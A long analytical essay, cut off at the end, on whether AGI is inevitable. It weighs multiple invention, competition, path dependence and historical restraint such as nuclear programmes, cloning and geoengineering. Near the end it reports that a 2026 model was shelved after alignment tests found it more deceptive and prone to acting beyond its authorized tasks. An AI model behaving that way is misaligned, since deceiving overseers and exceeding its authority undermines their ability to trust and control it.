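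Important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular target drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Potter looked only at major inventions, about 190 from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort behind 105 of them (55%), and in 72 (38%) at least two of the efforts worked or nearly worked. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The 55% includes cases where someone only described a workable idea, as Julius Lilienfeld did when he patented something like a transistor in 1926, before anyone had the materials to build one. Even so, it is well short of the legal scholar Mark Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams independently arrived at almost every significant technology. Potter also had to guess in many cases whether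 the efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, began work on vulcanized rubber only after he got hold of a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

Rates this high still leave room for inventions that nobody makes. Suppose the number of people who independently succeed at an invention follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, a standard model for many people each having a small chance. Nobody succeeds with probability e^(−μ). Among the inventions that somebody does make, the share with two or more inventors is

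1 − μe^(−μ) / (1 − e^(−μ)).

Setting this to Potter's 38% gives μ ≈ 0.9, which implies that about 41% of comparable inventions were never made in the period when they could have been. His 55% gives μ ≈ 1.4 and about 24%. The model is crude because it gives every invention the same μ and ignores Merton's forestalled rivals, who would push the true μ up. But it explains how multiples can be common while many feasible inventions go unmade, which is easy to overlook because a list of famous inventions omits them.

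AGI probably has a high μ. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, and hardly anyone in the field doubts that AGI would be important. Multiples are therefore strong evidence that no single researcher or laboratory is necessary for AGI, but they tell us little about whether a society that wanted to stop could do so. Hall and Héroult were both trying to make cheap aluminium, in countries where success would make them rich, and nobody was trying to prevent it. Multiples measure how many other inventors could take someone's place when people want the invention, whereas a law or a widely shared taboo would affect all those inventors at once.

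The evidence is mixed for Barnett and colleagues' other observation, that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That was fast, but OpenAI was looking for ways to use more computing power. Crawford (2022) lists inventions that seem to have come strangely late, including the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine, and argues that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. If the prerequisites include people willing to pay, the observation is close to a truism, and the dispute is about whether anyone will be willing (or allowed) to pay.

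### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless had in common. Both irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities in grids around plazas, used currency and the number zero, wore dyed cotton and built in monumental stone. Both had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional soldiers. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare these similarities to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, which evolved separately but have much the same camera-like structure.

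The list omits the differences. The Aztecs had no iron tools, gunpowder or ocean-going ships. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but as far as archaeologists know, nobody there built a cart. The Inca governed millions of people using knotted cords in place of writing. Some of these gaps are easy to explain, since a cart is much less useful without an ox or a horse to pull it. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, because they expect convergence only among societies with similar problems and resources. But the claim then predicts less, and explaining away each gap makes it harder to refute.

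The comparison is also between two large networks of societies, so it is closer to two independent observations than to dozens. The Spanish invented little of what is on the list. Their zero came from India by way of Arabic mathematics, and their alphabet came from the eastern Mediterranean. The Aztecs also inherited much from earlier Mesoamerican peoples. Better evidence is that farming and states arose independently in several parts of the world, though some regions developed them thousands of years after others. This supports convergence on broad capabilities, the kind that Bostrom's completion conjecture concerns.

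Twentieth-century science offers a smaller but cleaner test of whether discoveries are inevitable. The First World War cut off scientists on each side from the other's journals and conferences, and the share of citations going to enemy work fell by 85%. If science could develop in only one way, the two sides should have kept making the same discoveries. Clancy describes a study that found the titles of their papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on similar problems.

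Yet it isn't clear that American mathematics improved much when the barrier came down, since the number of papers and their citations hardly changed. Clancy thinks the main trunk of knowledge is robust, but not the branches and twigs. This seems about right, though the barrier was never complete and the most important results may have crossed it.

### Competition

Unlike the preceding evidence, Allan Dafoe's theory explains why a society would adopt a technology it dislikes. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he recalled a saying among historians that technology merely opens a door, and replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

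When one group adopts a new technology and becomes richer or better armed, a group that was free to ignore the technology has to copy the adopter or lose land, customers and capital to it. Either way, after enough time most of the surviving societies use the technology, even if most people at first preferred not to and no one wanted the overall result.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says Japan forgot the technology, which is probably an overstatement, since some gunsmiths kept working throughout. But Japan fell far behind. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. The shogunate collapsed within about 15 years, and the new government set out to learn every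 Western industrial technique it could.

Japan could wait so long partly because it was an island. A simple formula brings out the role of such protection. Suppose a rival that adopts a technology gains on the abstainer by a fraction g each year, and the abstainer can hold out until the rival is B times as strong. If they start level, the abstainer has

T = ln B / ln(1 + g)

years. With B = 5, an advantage of 1% a year leaves about 160 years and an advantage of 10% leaves about 17. (The figures are invented.) So competition exerts a strong pull towards technologies that give a large advantage quickly, and a weak one towards those with a slow payoff or where the abstainer has an ocean, a strong ally or a nuclear deterrent. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks claims about falling behind an adversary still move domestic politics.

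Competition can also reduce differences in the form a technology takes. In Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, British local politics produced small local power stations. Path dependence preserved these systems, which suited the country's politics, for some decades. Dafoe emphasizes that they survived until they became too expensive, and that Britain moved towards a national grid under the pressure of war.

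The theory is hard to test. Wars are rare, so Dafoe argues that much of the pressure works through anticipation. Governments imagine losing and adapt beforehand, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. He admits that an observer could equally explain the same behaviour by an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. Japan is useful evidence for him because the pressure visibly came from outside, but he says few cases are that clear.

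Whether AGI can be avoided depends a lot on whether one state is choosing or all capable states are. Under Dafoe's mechanism, a state with capable rivals has little chance of avoiding a decisive technology by abstaining alone. But the mechanism operates only once somebody adopts the technology. If every state able to build it held back, none would lose ground to an adopter, though each would be tempted to cheat. The mechanism is therefore a reason to expect an agreement among them to be fragile, and how fragile depends on whether they can detect cheating in time. It also favours only technologies that strengthen whoever adopts them. An AGI that its makers couldn't control might not, although they could still build it in the mistaken belief that it would.

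### Full automation

Barnett and colleagues rely on the same pressure when they predict that AI will replace human workers instead of assisting them. A tool that assists people can do only as much as they have time for. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. They think this holds for virtually every job, so they expect companies selling assistance to eventually lose to companies selling replacements.

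Whether the robot wins depends on its price, and the price it has to beat keeps moving. Let w be the cleaner's hourly wage, c the hourly cost of the tool and m the number of rooms the cleaner finishes in an hour. The robot is cheaper once it can clean a room for less than

(w + c) / m.

If a cleaner earns $20 an hour, uses a tool costing $4 an hour and cleans four rooms an hour, a robot has to cost less than $6 a room to replace the cleaner. A tool that doubles the cleaner's speed at the same cost lowers this limit to $3, as does a fall in the wage to $8. Better tools and lower wages can therefore both postpone replacement, but not forever if robots keep getting cheaper, because people can't live on a wage near zero and can supervise only so many rooms. The essay seems right on this point, at least for buyers who care only about having a clean room.

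Some buyers want a human to do the work. People still pay to watch humans play chess, decades after computers overtook the best players. A legislature can also require a human judge or teacher, however cheap the alternative is. Barnett and colleagues reply that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall behind, but a nation could use AI heavily in science and defence while reserving some occupations for people. It would lose some output, but a smaller g in the formula above would give it more time. Their argument suggests that widespread automation is likely if AI becomes capable and cheap enough, but it gives much less support to the claim that people will have no say over which jobs remain.

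### Many routes to one goal

Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that a technology needs only one workable approach to succeed. He therefore considers it a basic error to conclude that a technology is impossible because one proposed step can't work, as critics often do. A sceptic could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but they didn't need to reproduce it to fly. The Manhattan Project needed only one way of producing material for a bomb and pursued several, each of which some critics expected to fail.

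With k independent routes that each have a chance p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Five routes at 30% each give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, even though each route will probably fail.

The result depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose all five need the same difficult step, which has a 50% chance of working, and each has a 60% chance of succeeding if it does. Any single route still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%. Adding a hundred more such routes would not raise it above 50%.

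Gwern accepts this exception and gives an example from genetics. One proposed way to produce a highly optimized human genome is to breed embryos through many generations in the laboratory. This requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure for doing so. The alternative is to synthesize the genome directly, and chemists have many ways of joining nucleotides. Gwern bets on synthesis, although embryo breeding has a head start. Fusion power may have a shared bottleneck that has lasted. Physicists have tried many reactor designs since the 1950s, but every design has to keep its fuel hot and dense for long enough, and none has yet led to a commercial power plant.

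The existence of many possible routes to AGI is a good answer to someone who thinks AGI is impossible because today's language models have some flaw. Researchers can fix the flaw, work around it or try a different kind of system. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks governments could stop AGI, since most known routes need advanced chips, electricity and a great deal of money. A limit on large training runs would affect all of these routes, unless one turned out to need little computing power. The Manhattan Project's routes also looked independent to a physicist, but the same government was paying for all of them.

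### Path dependence and the hardware lottery

When several technologies could serve the same purpose, accidents may determine which one people adopt. The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of this in 1985. Typists learned the layout because most machines had it, and offices bought machines that had it because typists knew it, so people kept using it after the mechanical typewriters it was designed for were replaced. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a faster rival, the Dvorak layout, was poor. If they are right, QWERTY may still have become the standard by accident, but it probably didn't leave typists with a much slower layout.

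Brian Arthur's 1989 model explains how such an accident becomes permanent. Technologies A and B compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. In a simple version, half the users prefer A by an amount d and half prefer B by the same amount, while each existing user of a technology adds r to its value for newcomers. Someone who prefers B will still choose A if

r(n_A − n_B) > d,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of users so far. With d = 10 and r = 1, a lead of eleven users is enough. After that everybody chooses A and the lead only grows. The order in which people happened to arrive has picked the winner, and Arthur showed that it can pick the technology that would have been worse in the long run.

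But if A is so much better that even the first users all prefer it, A wins in every history. Dafoe suspects this is usually the case, and he calls many claims of path dependence "probably overstated". He thinks costs and benefits generally matter more than early choices, though people sometimes argue that electric cars could have beaten petrol cars a century ago given enough early investment. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a moderate position, that early investment might have brought viable electric cars forward by five or ten years. Neither offered data, and the answer surely varies by technology. Under Arthur's model, it depends on how the difference in quality compares with the benefit of joining the majority, so that is the comparison to measure.

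In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an AI research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only around 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics chips that companies had developed largely for video games. That success led chipmakers to design new chips for neural networks, which made ideas that suit those chips cheaper to test relative to other ideas.

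Dafoe draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same delay. He thinks the breakthroughs could not have had their effect much earlier, because computing cost too much, and were unlikely to come much later, because once computing was cheap any doctoral student could have tried them. On his account, somebody was going to succeed at around that time.

Hooker and Dafoe can both be right. Cheap computing may have made some kind of powerful AI likely within a decade or two, while the particular chips that gamers wanted favoured neural networks over other designs. The choice of design affects how easily people can inspect or control the result. Dafoe's window was also inevitable only in a weaker sense, because its timing depended on decades of spending on chips.

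### A few decisive events

Some critics of Barnett and colleagues object that a smooth account of history overlooks how much more some moments matter than others. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He was right, and if he had reported it as genuine, a nuclear war might have followed. The critics argue that if a few people and events have outsized effects, small accidents should compound across thousands of technologies until histories that began alike have little in common.

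Defenders of inevitability answer that differences in how technologies affect societies shrink again over time. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but movable type changed much less in China than in Europe because casting thousands of characters was so laborious. Digital type eventually made Chinese characters as easy to print as Latin letters. On this view, the length of the delay was an accident, but easier printing was bound to come because people keep looking for better ways to meet the same needs. One version of this answer holds that people can still choose who owns a technology and who benefits from it.

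Petrov's decision is poor evidence that accidents redirect technology, because a nuclear war might have ended technological development, and Bostrom's completion conjecture already makes an exception for that. To refute convergence, critics need an example of a small event that permanently turned a surviving civilization away from a useful technology. The defenders' examples, in turn, are biased by hindsight. Movable type looks inevitable because it eventually spread, but nobody now thinks to mention technologies that never recovered from an early accident.

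Even if the defenders of inevitability are right about the long run, the few people who control a technology's development can have plenty of choice about it while nearly everyone else cannot avoid it. Those few may be the only people who can stop it, though many of them will have heard that nobody can.

### Which claims the evidence supports

The historical evidence bears very unequally on the four claims that people may be making when they call AGI inevitable.

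| Evidence | Possible | Eventual | Soon | In this form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple discovery | Silent about things nobody has built | Strong where many people want the invention | Moderate, since gaps of a decade are common | Weak, since rivals often built different designs |
| Convergence of isolated societies | Silent about things nobody has built | Moderate, for broad capabilities under similar conditions | None | Mostly against |
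| Competition | None | Strong for one state among rivals, weaker for all states together | Strong if the advantage is large and quick | Favours whichever form gives the most power |
| Many routes | Moderate | Strong if the routes share no bottleneck | Moderate | Against, since any route will do |
| Path dependence and the hardware lottery | None | Little either way | Some reason to expect delays | Strong against |

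The evidence best supports the claim that technologies arrive eventually. Barnett and colleagues' claim that humanity tends to acquire broadly useful capabilities is well supported, but their claim that this happens "in roughly the same way" is much weaker. Competition matters most to whether a technology arrives soon, and its effect depends on how large an advantage the technology gives and how quickly, which for AGI must itself be forecast.

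Nearly all of this evidence comes from societies where many people wanted the technology and few tried to stop it. Tokugawa Japan, the main exception, resisted for more than two centuries.

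## Technologies that were delayed, limited or abandoned

Tokugawa Japan is one of many societies that held back a technology. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, lists technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many contemporaries thought them inevitable. The United States dropped its nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and nobody built Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The essay draws on a longer list, which Maas has put at about 160 candidate cases. Many still need analysis, and the ratings of how strong the restraint was in each case are subjective.

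Some of these technologies were delayed without anyone deciding to delay them. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, apparently because nobody thought of it until 1733. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This suggests that a false belief about the law can deter investment about as well as an actual ban.

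Nuclear weapons provide a better sample, because historians know roughly which states tried to get them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 71% and 76% of the programmes left no lasting arsenal. Some were never serious, but Sweden pursued a bomb from the 1940s, could have built one by the late 1950s, and formally gave up in 1968. Its leaders had come to think that a small arsenal would deter little and might draw the country into a war. The governing Social Democrats also wanted the money for welfare, and public opinion had turned against the bomb.

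### Recombinant DNA and human cloning

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a few still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not occur. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

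The full pause lasted about seven months. It worked partly because few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public grants, and the scientists asking for the pause were among those it would delay. It is good evidence that researchers can coordinate a short delay and use it to change how they do the work, but almost no evidence that they could have refused genetic engineering altogether, which hardly any of them wanted to do.

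The refusal to clone people has lasted much longer. In February 1997 a Scottish team announced that it had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning within a few years, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning. The United States has never passed a federal ban. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, there is no confirmed human clone.

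At first, the technology was too poor for human cloning. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a similar success rate in humans would have meant many miscarriages. This explanation has weakened over time. Researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a team in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. People kept refusing to clone humans as the technique improved, so the norm against cloning probably has some effect of its own, though it is hard to say how much because few people want a clone. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* mentions a related case, the researcher in China who genetically modified humans before his arrest. He broke the norm against genetically modifying humans, but nobody else announced a gene-edited baby for years afterwards.

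### What refusal costs

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for cases in which restraint was expensive, and the organization's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three he investigated. The table gives his rough estimates and what he found about who could have profited.

| Technology | Value forgone | Who could have captured it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | A large country might gain about $10 billion a year | Scientists and environmental groups who oppose experiments |
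| Nuclear power | Billions to tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives or more, in some countries | Power companies and their customers, in part | Safety rules, referendums and reactions to accidents |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more | A vaccine maker might have earned billions | Ethics boards |

Geoengineering here means spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. Publishing about the idea was taboo among scientists until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen did so in 2006. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009.

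Some outdoor geoengineering experiments have been called off or shut down. A Harvard team designed a balloon to release a few kilograms of particles and, according to AEI's *The promise of geoengineering*, planned to launch it from northern Sweden in the summer of 2021. The first flight would have released no particles, but a coalition that included the Saami Council objected, and the balloon never flew. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes a city council shutting down a trial of a machine that sprays sea-salt mist.

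Large countries seem unwilling to use geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, and opponents stop the experiments that could provide that evidence. The lack of evidence also makes it less certain how much the world loses by not using geoengineering. AI Impacts judges the risks to be much smaller than those of continued warming, but it's hard to be confident of that without the experiments.

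The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The nuclear power study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) supposes that a fifth of this, 800 million megawatt-hours, moved from coal to nuclear plants that produced it for $20 less per megawatt-hour. This would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, since air pollution from coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour. The weak point is the $20 figure, which assumes that better regulation would make American reactors far cheaper. The study finds almost no financial saving over natural gas, so the temptation to build nuclear plants has probably shrunk as gas has replaced coal.

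American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, which Heninger attributes to increasingly strict rules that often changed during construction. Such restraint can sustain itself, because an industry that builds few plants doesn't learn to build them cheaply. Until about 1970, costs had fallen by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. But the restraint was local, as France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut down after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

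How much credit protesters deserve for such outcomes depends on what would have happened without them:

effect of protest = P(restraint with protest) − P(restraint without protest).

The first term can be below 100% even though the restraint happened, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Rough estimates from a few hours' reading on each case put the effect at 30–60 percentage points for the Swedish balloon, 30–50 for Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 1–15 for Sweden's decision against the bomb. The numbers are close to guesses, but the order is plausible. Protesters had the most influence over a university experiment and a product that shoppers could refuse, and the least over a government's decision about its own security.

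In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have brought Covid vaccines forward by two months, or by six if researchers had skipped the usual preparation. Two months would have saved 90,000–110,000 American lives if the pandemic's deaths are spread evenly over 25 months, but only 20,000 if the estimate is based on monthly deaths before and after the vaccines. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a separate study that put the gain at one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. Both ranges span a factor of eight, so the uncertainty about years of life comes entirely from uncertainty about the number of months gained.

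Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, counts three major efforts to set up such studies in 2020 and 2021. One took place after a delay of months, when regulators had already approved several vaccines without it. Heninger attributes the delay to the incentives of ethics boards. Critics blame a board if a volunteer dies in a study it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for the people who die during a delay.

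In all three cases, most of the benefit would have gone to the general public. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A trillion dollars spread over the whole world may not tempt anyone in particular. AI companies expect to collect much of the value they create, so the totals in the table make these cases look more like AI than they are.

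### Counting what nobody built

We can't estimate how common restraint is from a list of 160 cases, because nobody has a matching list of the tempting technologies that people built. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records. Maas points out that people remember new weapons and failed treaties but mostly forget weapons that were planned and never built. *Technologies in Decline* similarly criticizes scholars for studying the rise of technologies much more than their fall.

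Suppose people restrained a share s of the technologies that someone badly wanted, and historians record every one that somebody built but only a share v of the restrained ones. Restraint then makes up

sv / (1 − s + sv)

of the recorded cases. If s is 40% and v is 25%, this comes to only 14%, and a reader of the record would conclude that restraint is rare.

The opposite error is to count a technology as restrained when it failed because it worked badly. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A critic found this deeply implausible and suspected that the batteries were too weak, since battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. The critic is probably right about the main cause. But Maas warns that people too readily argue this way when they assume that a state that gave up a weapon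 must have known it wouldn't work.

These errors push the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is. A better method would start from old forecasts and research plans, pick the technologies that experts at the time considered feasible and valuable, and trace what happened to each. The count of nuclear programmes comes close to this, so there is good reason to give it more weight than the rest of the list.

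### Substitutes and decisive advantages

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. In their view, people can't give up a technology with unique capabilities that quickly gives its adopters an overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons, the printing press, British industrial machinery or strong encryption. They set human cloning aside because its benefits would come too slowly, and add that only one generation has had the option.

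They are right that thirty years without human cloning is weak evidence about technologies with immediate benefits. But their own examples support the rule less consistently.

Nuclear weapons fit the rule if the agent is the whole world. The United States tested a bomb within seven years of the discovery of fission, and no agreement has eliminated nuclear weapons since. The most ambitious attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that one of them concludes the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

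The rule is less accurate for individual states, since most of those that could build a nuclear bomb haven't. Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of them, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection as a substitute. That is reasonable, but it means that whether a weapon has a substitute depends partly on states' diplomatic choices.

Encryption seems to have escaped control because anyone could copy the software almost for free and programmers outside the United States could write their own. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave officials a back door. Barnett and colleagues say that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Copying and foreign development would have defeated the controls even if encryption had been only mildly useful. A trained AI model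 is also easy to copy once somebody leaks it, but training a new one at the frontier takes a great deal of specialized hardware.

The printing press is the weakest example. Catholic monarchs who licensed and censored printers were trying to control what the presses printed, and most were happy to have presses. Censorship also didn't fail everywhere, since Protestantism made little headway in Spain or Italy. If the press was decisive, the Ottoman Empire is a better test of whether a society can go without a decisive technology. Muslims there did not set up a press to print in Turkish until the 1720s, more than two and a half centuries after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans banned printing or readers preferred manuscripts.

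In *Technocalvinism*, a response to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago argues that the essay's position is unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that anything people failed to develop wasn't decisively important. For example, they could reply that the press must not have been decisive for the Ottomans. Barnett and colleagues also allow that people may delay a decisive technology, without saying for how long, so no date could prove them wrong.

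Fixing both points in advance would make the rule testable. A clear refutation would be a technology that experts at the time thought decisive, that had no substitute, and that several rival states could have built for thirty years but didn't. None of the cases above clearly qualifies. Biological weapons fail the last condition because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against them but continued its programme in secret. The lack of a refutation is some evidence for the rule, but so few technologies meet the conditions that the rule has hardly been tested.

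The two sides disagree less about timing than their slogans suggest. In an earlier debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that regulators working within existing institutions might delay AI research for 50 years by steadily tightening the rules, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. AI Impacts reports his argument and agrees that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. Heninger considers that useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a longer one. The difference between a 50-year delay and a permanent refusal may not matter much to people alive today.

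### Steering without a ban

Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, so governments and investors paid for wind and solar power long before either could compete on cost, as both now do. Drago says renewables provide close to half of the world's electricity, but they provide about a third. Drago's figure is nearer to their share of generating capacity.

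Solar power is consistent with the rule about substitutes, since solar panels and coal plants both produce electricity, but it shows that people can create a substitute on purpose. A technology that seems irreplaceable today may therefore not stay that way. Drago hopes to create such a substitute with AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. He admits that there may be less time for this than there was for energy, where the world had a long gap between industrialization and catastrophic warming to develop alternatives. The shift away from coal has also taken decades, and the world still burns a great deal of it.

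### Which of the helpful features AI has

Maas finds that several features that helped restrain technologies in the past are weak or absent for AI, and doesn't claim that the historical record makes restraint on AI likely. The table combines these features with others from the cases above.

| Feature that helped restraint | Past example | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long development with nothing to sell on the way | Space-based missile defence | Absent, since companies sell each new model |
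| One institution in charge | The Soviet computer network | Absent, since several companies and states compete |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power, human cloning | Partial, and strongest against local data centres |
| Facilities that inspectors can recognize | Nuclear reactors | Partial, since data centres are easy to see but their computations are not |
| Few producers | CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer | Present for the most advanced chips |
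| An adequate substitute | Coal and gas in place of nuclear power | Mostly absent for general-purpose AI |
| Officials who face blame for harm but not for delay | Medical ethics boards | Mostly absent |

The two features that AI most clearly lacks would make a company or state more likely to hold back alone. AI firms can sell the technology before it is finished, which gives them money and a reason to continue. They also have rivals, so one firm can't end the work by stopping.

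The prospects for a joint limit on AI depend more on chips than on software. Hatz reports that scholars commonly doubt that inspectors could verify an agreement about software, and that there is no shared view of AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. But some of the works under review argue that verification could be manageable if it focused on hardware, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. They also warn that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that hardware controls do little once somebody has released a trained model.

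Even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so building half as many roughly halves the waste. But AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a limit that every country but one obeyed could still fail completely.

### Restraint within AI

AI developers abandon some of their own systems. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases of organizations abandoning a system, usually after putting it into use. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of them, as might be expected in a database of controversies. The researchers also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organizations had abandoned and 5 that they thought should have been. Ethical concerns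 contributed to only 3 of these 17 cases, while technical problems such as poor data or weak performance contributed to 14. The survey had just 28 usable responses, but it suggests that developers who drop a project before the public hears of it mostly do so because it isn't working.

Many of the systems come back. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh left such cases out of their count. But many survey respondents expected their organizations to revisit abandoned projects when they had more time or staff, so some of the 91 cases counted may be long delays. The 91 cases also concern particular products, and a company can drop a hiring tool without slowing the development of AGI.

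A more relevant case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. Anthropic and Google both released new models that autumn, so the delay probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that same month, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. The episode is good evidence that safety tests can delay a release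 even while companies are racing each other, but it doesn't show that a company would stop building more capable models.

Local governments have restricted the construction of data centres. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting applications for data centres for a year. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 and then began admitting a limited number of efficient ones. Developers meanwhile built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. A city can largely decide whether a data centre is built within its limits, but it has very little influence over how much computing power AI companies can buy. If many places refused at once, they could raise costs and slow construction, but companies would still have a strong incentive to find somewhere willing.

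A local moratorium can also end in acceptance. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a panel of residents studied them. The council then allowed the work under local safety rules, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main biotechnology centres.

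## The assumption that human nature stays fixed

A forecaster can accept all these cases of restraint and still expect none for AI, believing that people are too competitive to give up something so valuable. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made this argument more openly than most. Citing humans' "natural competitiveness", he wrote that people will build superhuman intelligence if they can, even if every government is "in deadly fear of it". He argued that the economic, military and "even artistic" advantage of each advance in automation is so compelling that banning these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

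Fisher and Severini point out that competitiveness was new to his argument, since his 1983 version made no claims about human society. The philosopher David Chalmers had identified two mechanisms in such forecasts, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, and Fisher and Severini propose adding a "competition explosion".

Vinge's argument, like Dafoe's theory of competition, is stronger when applied to one state among rivals than to all of them together. It is strongest if each government fears its rival's machine and trusts its own.

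### What the other traits do in a forecast

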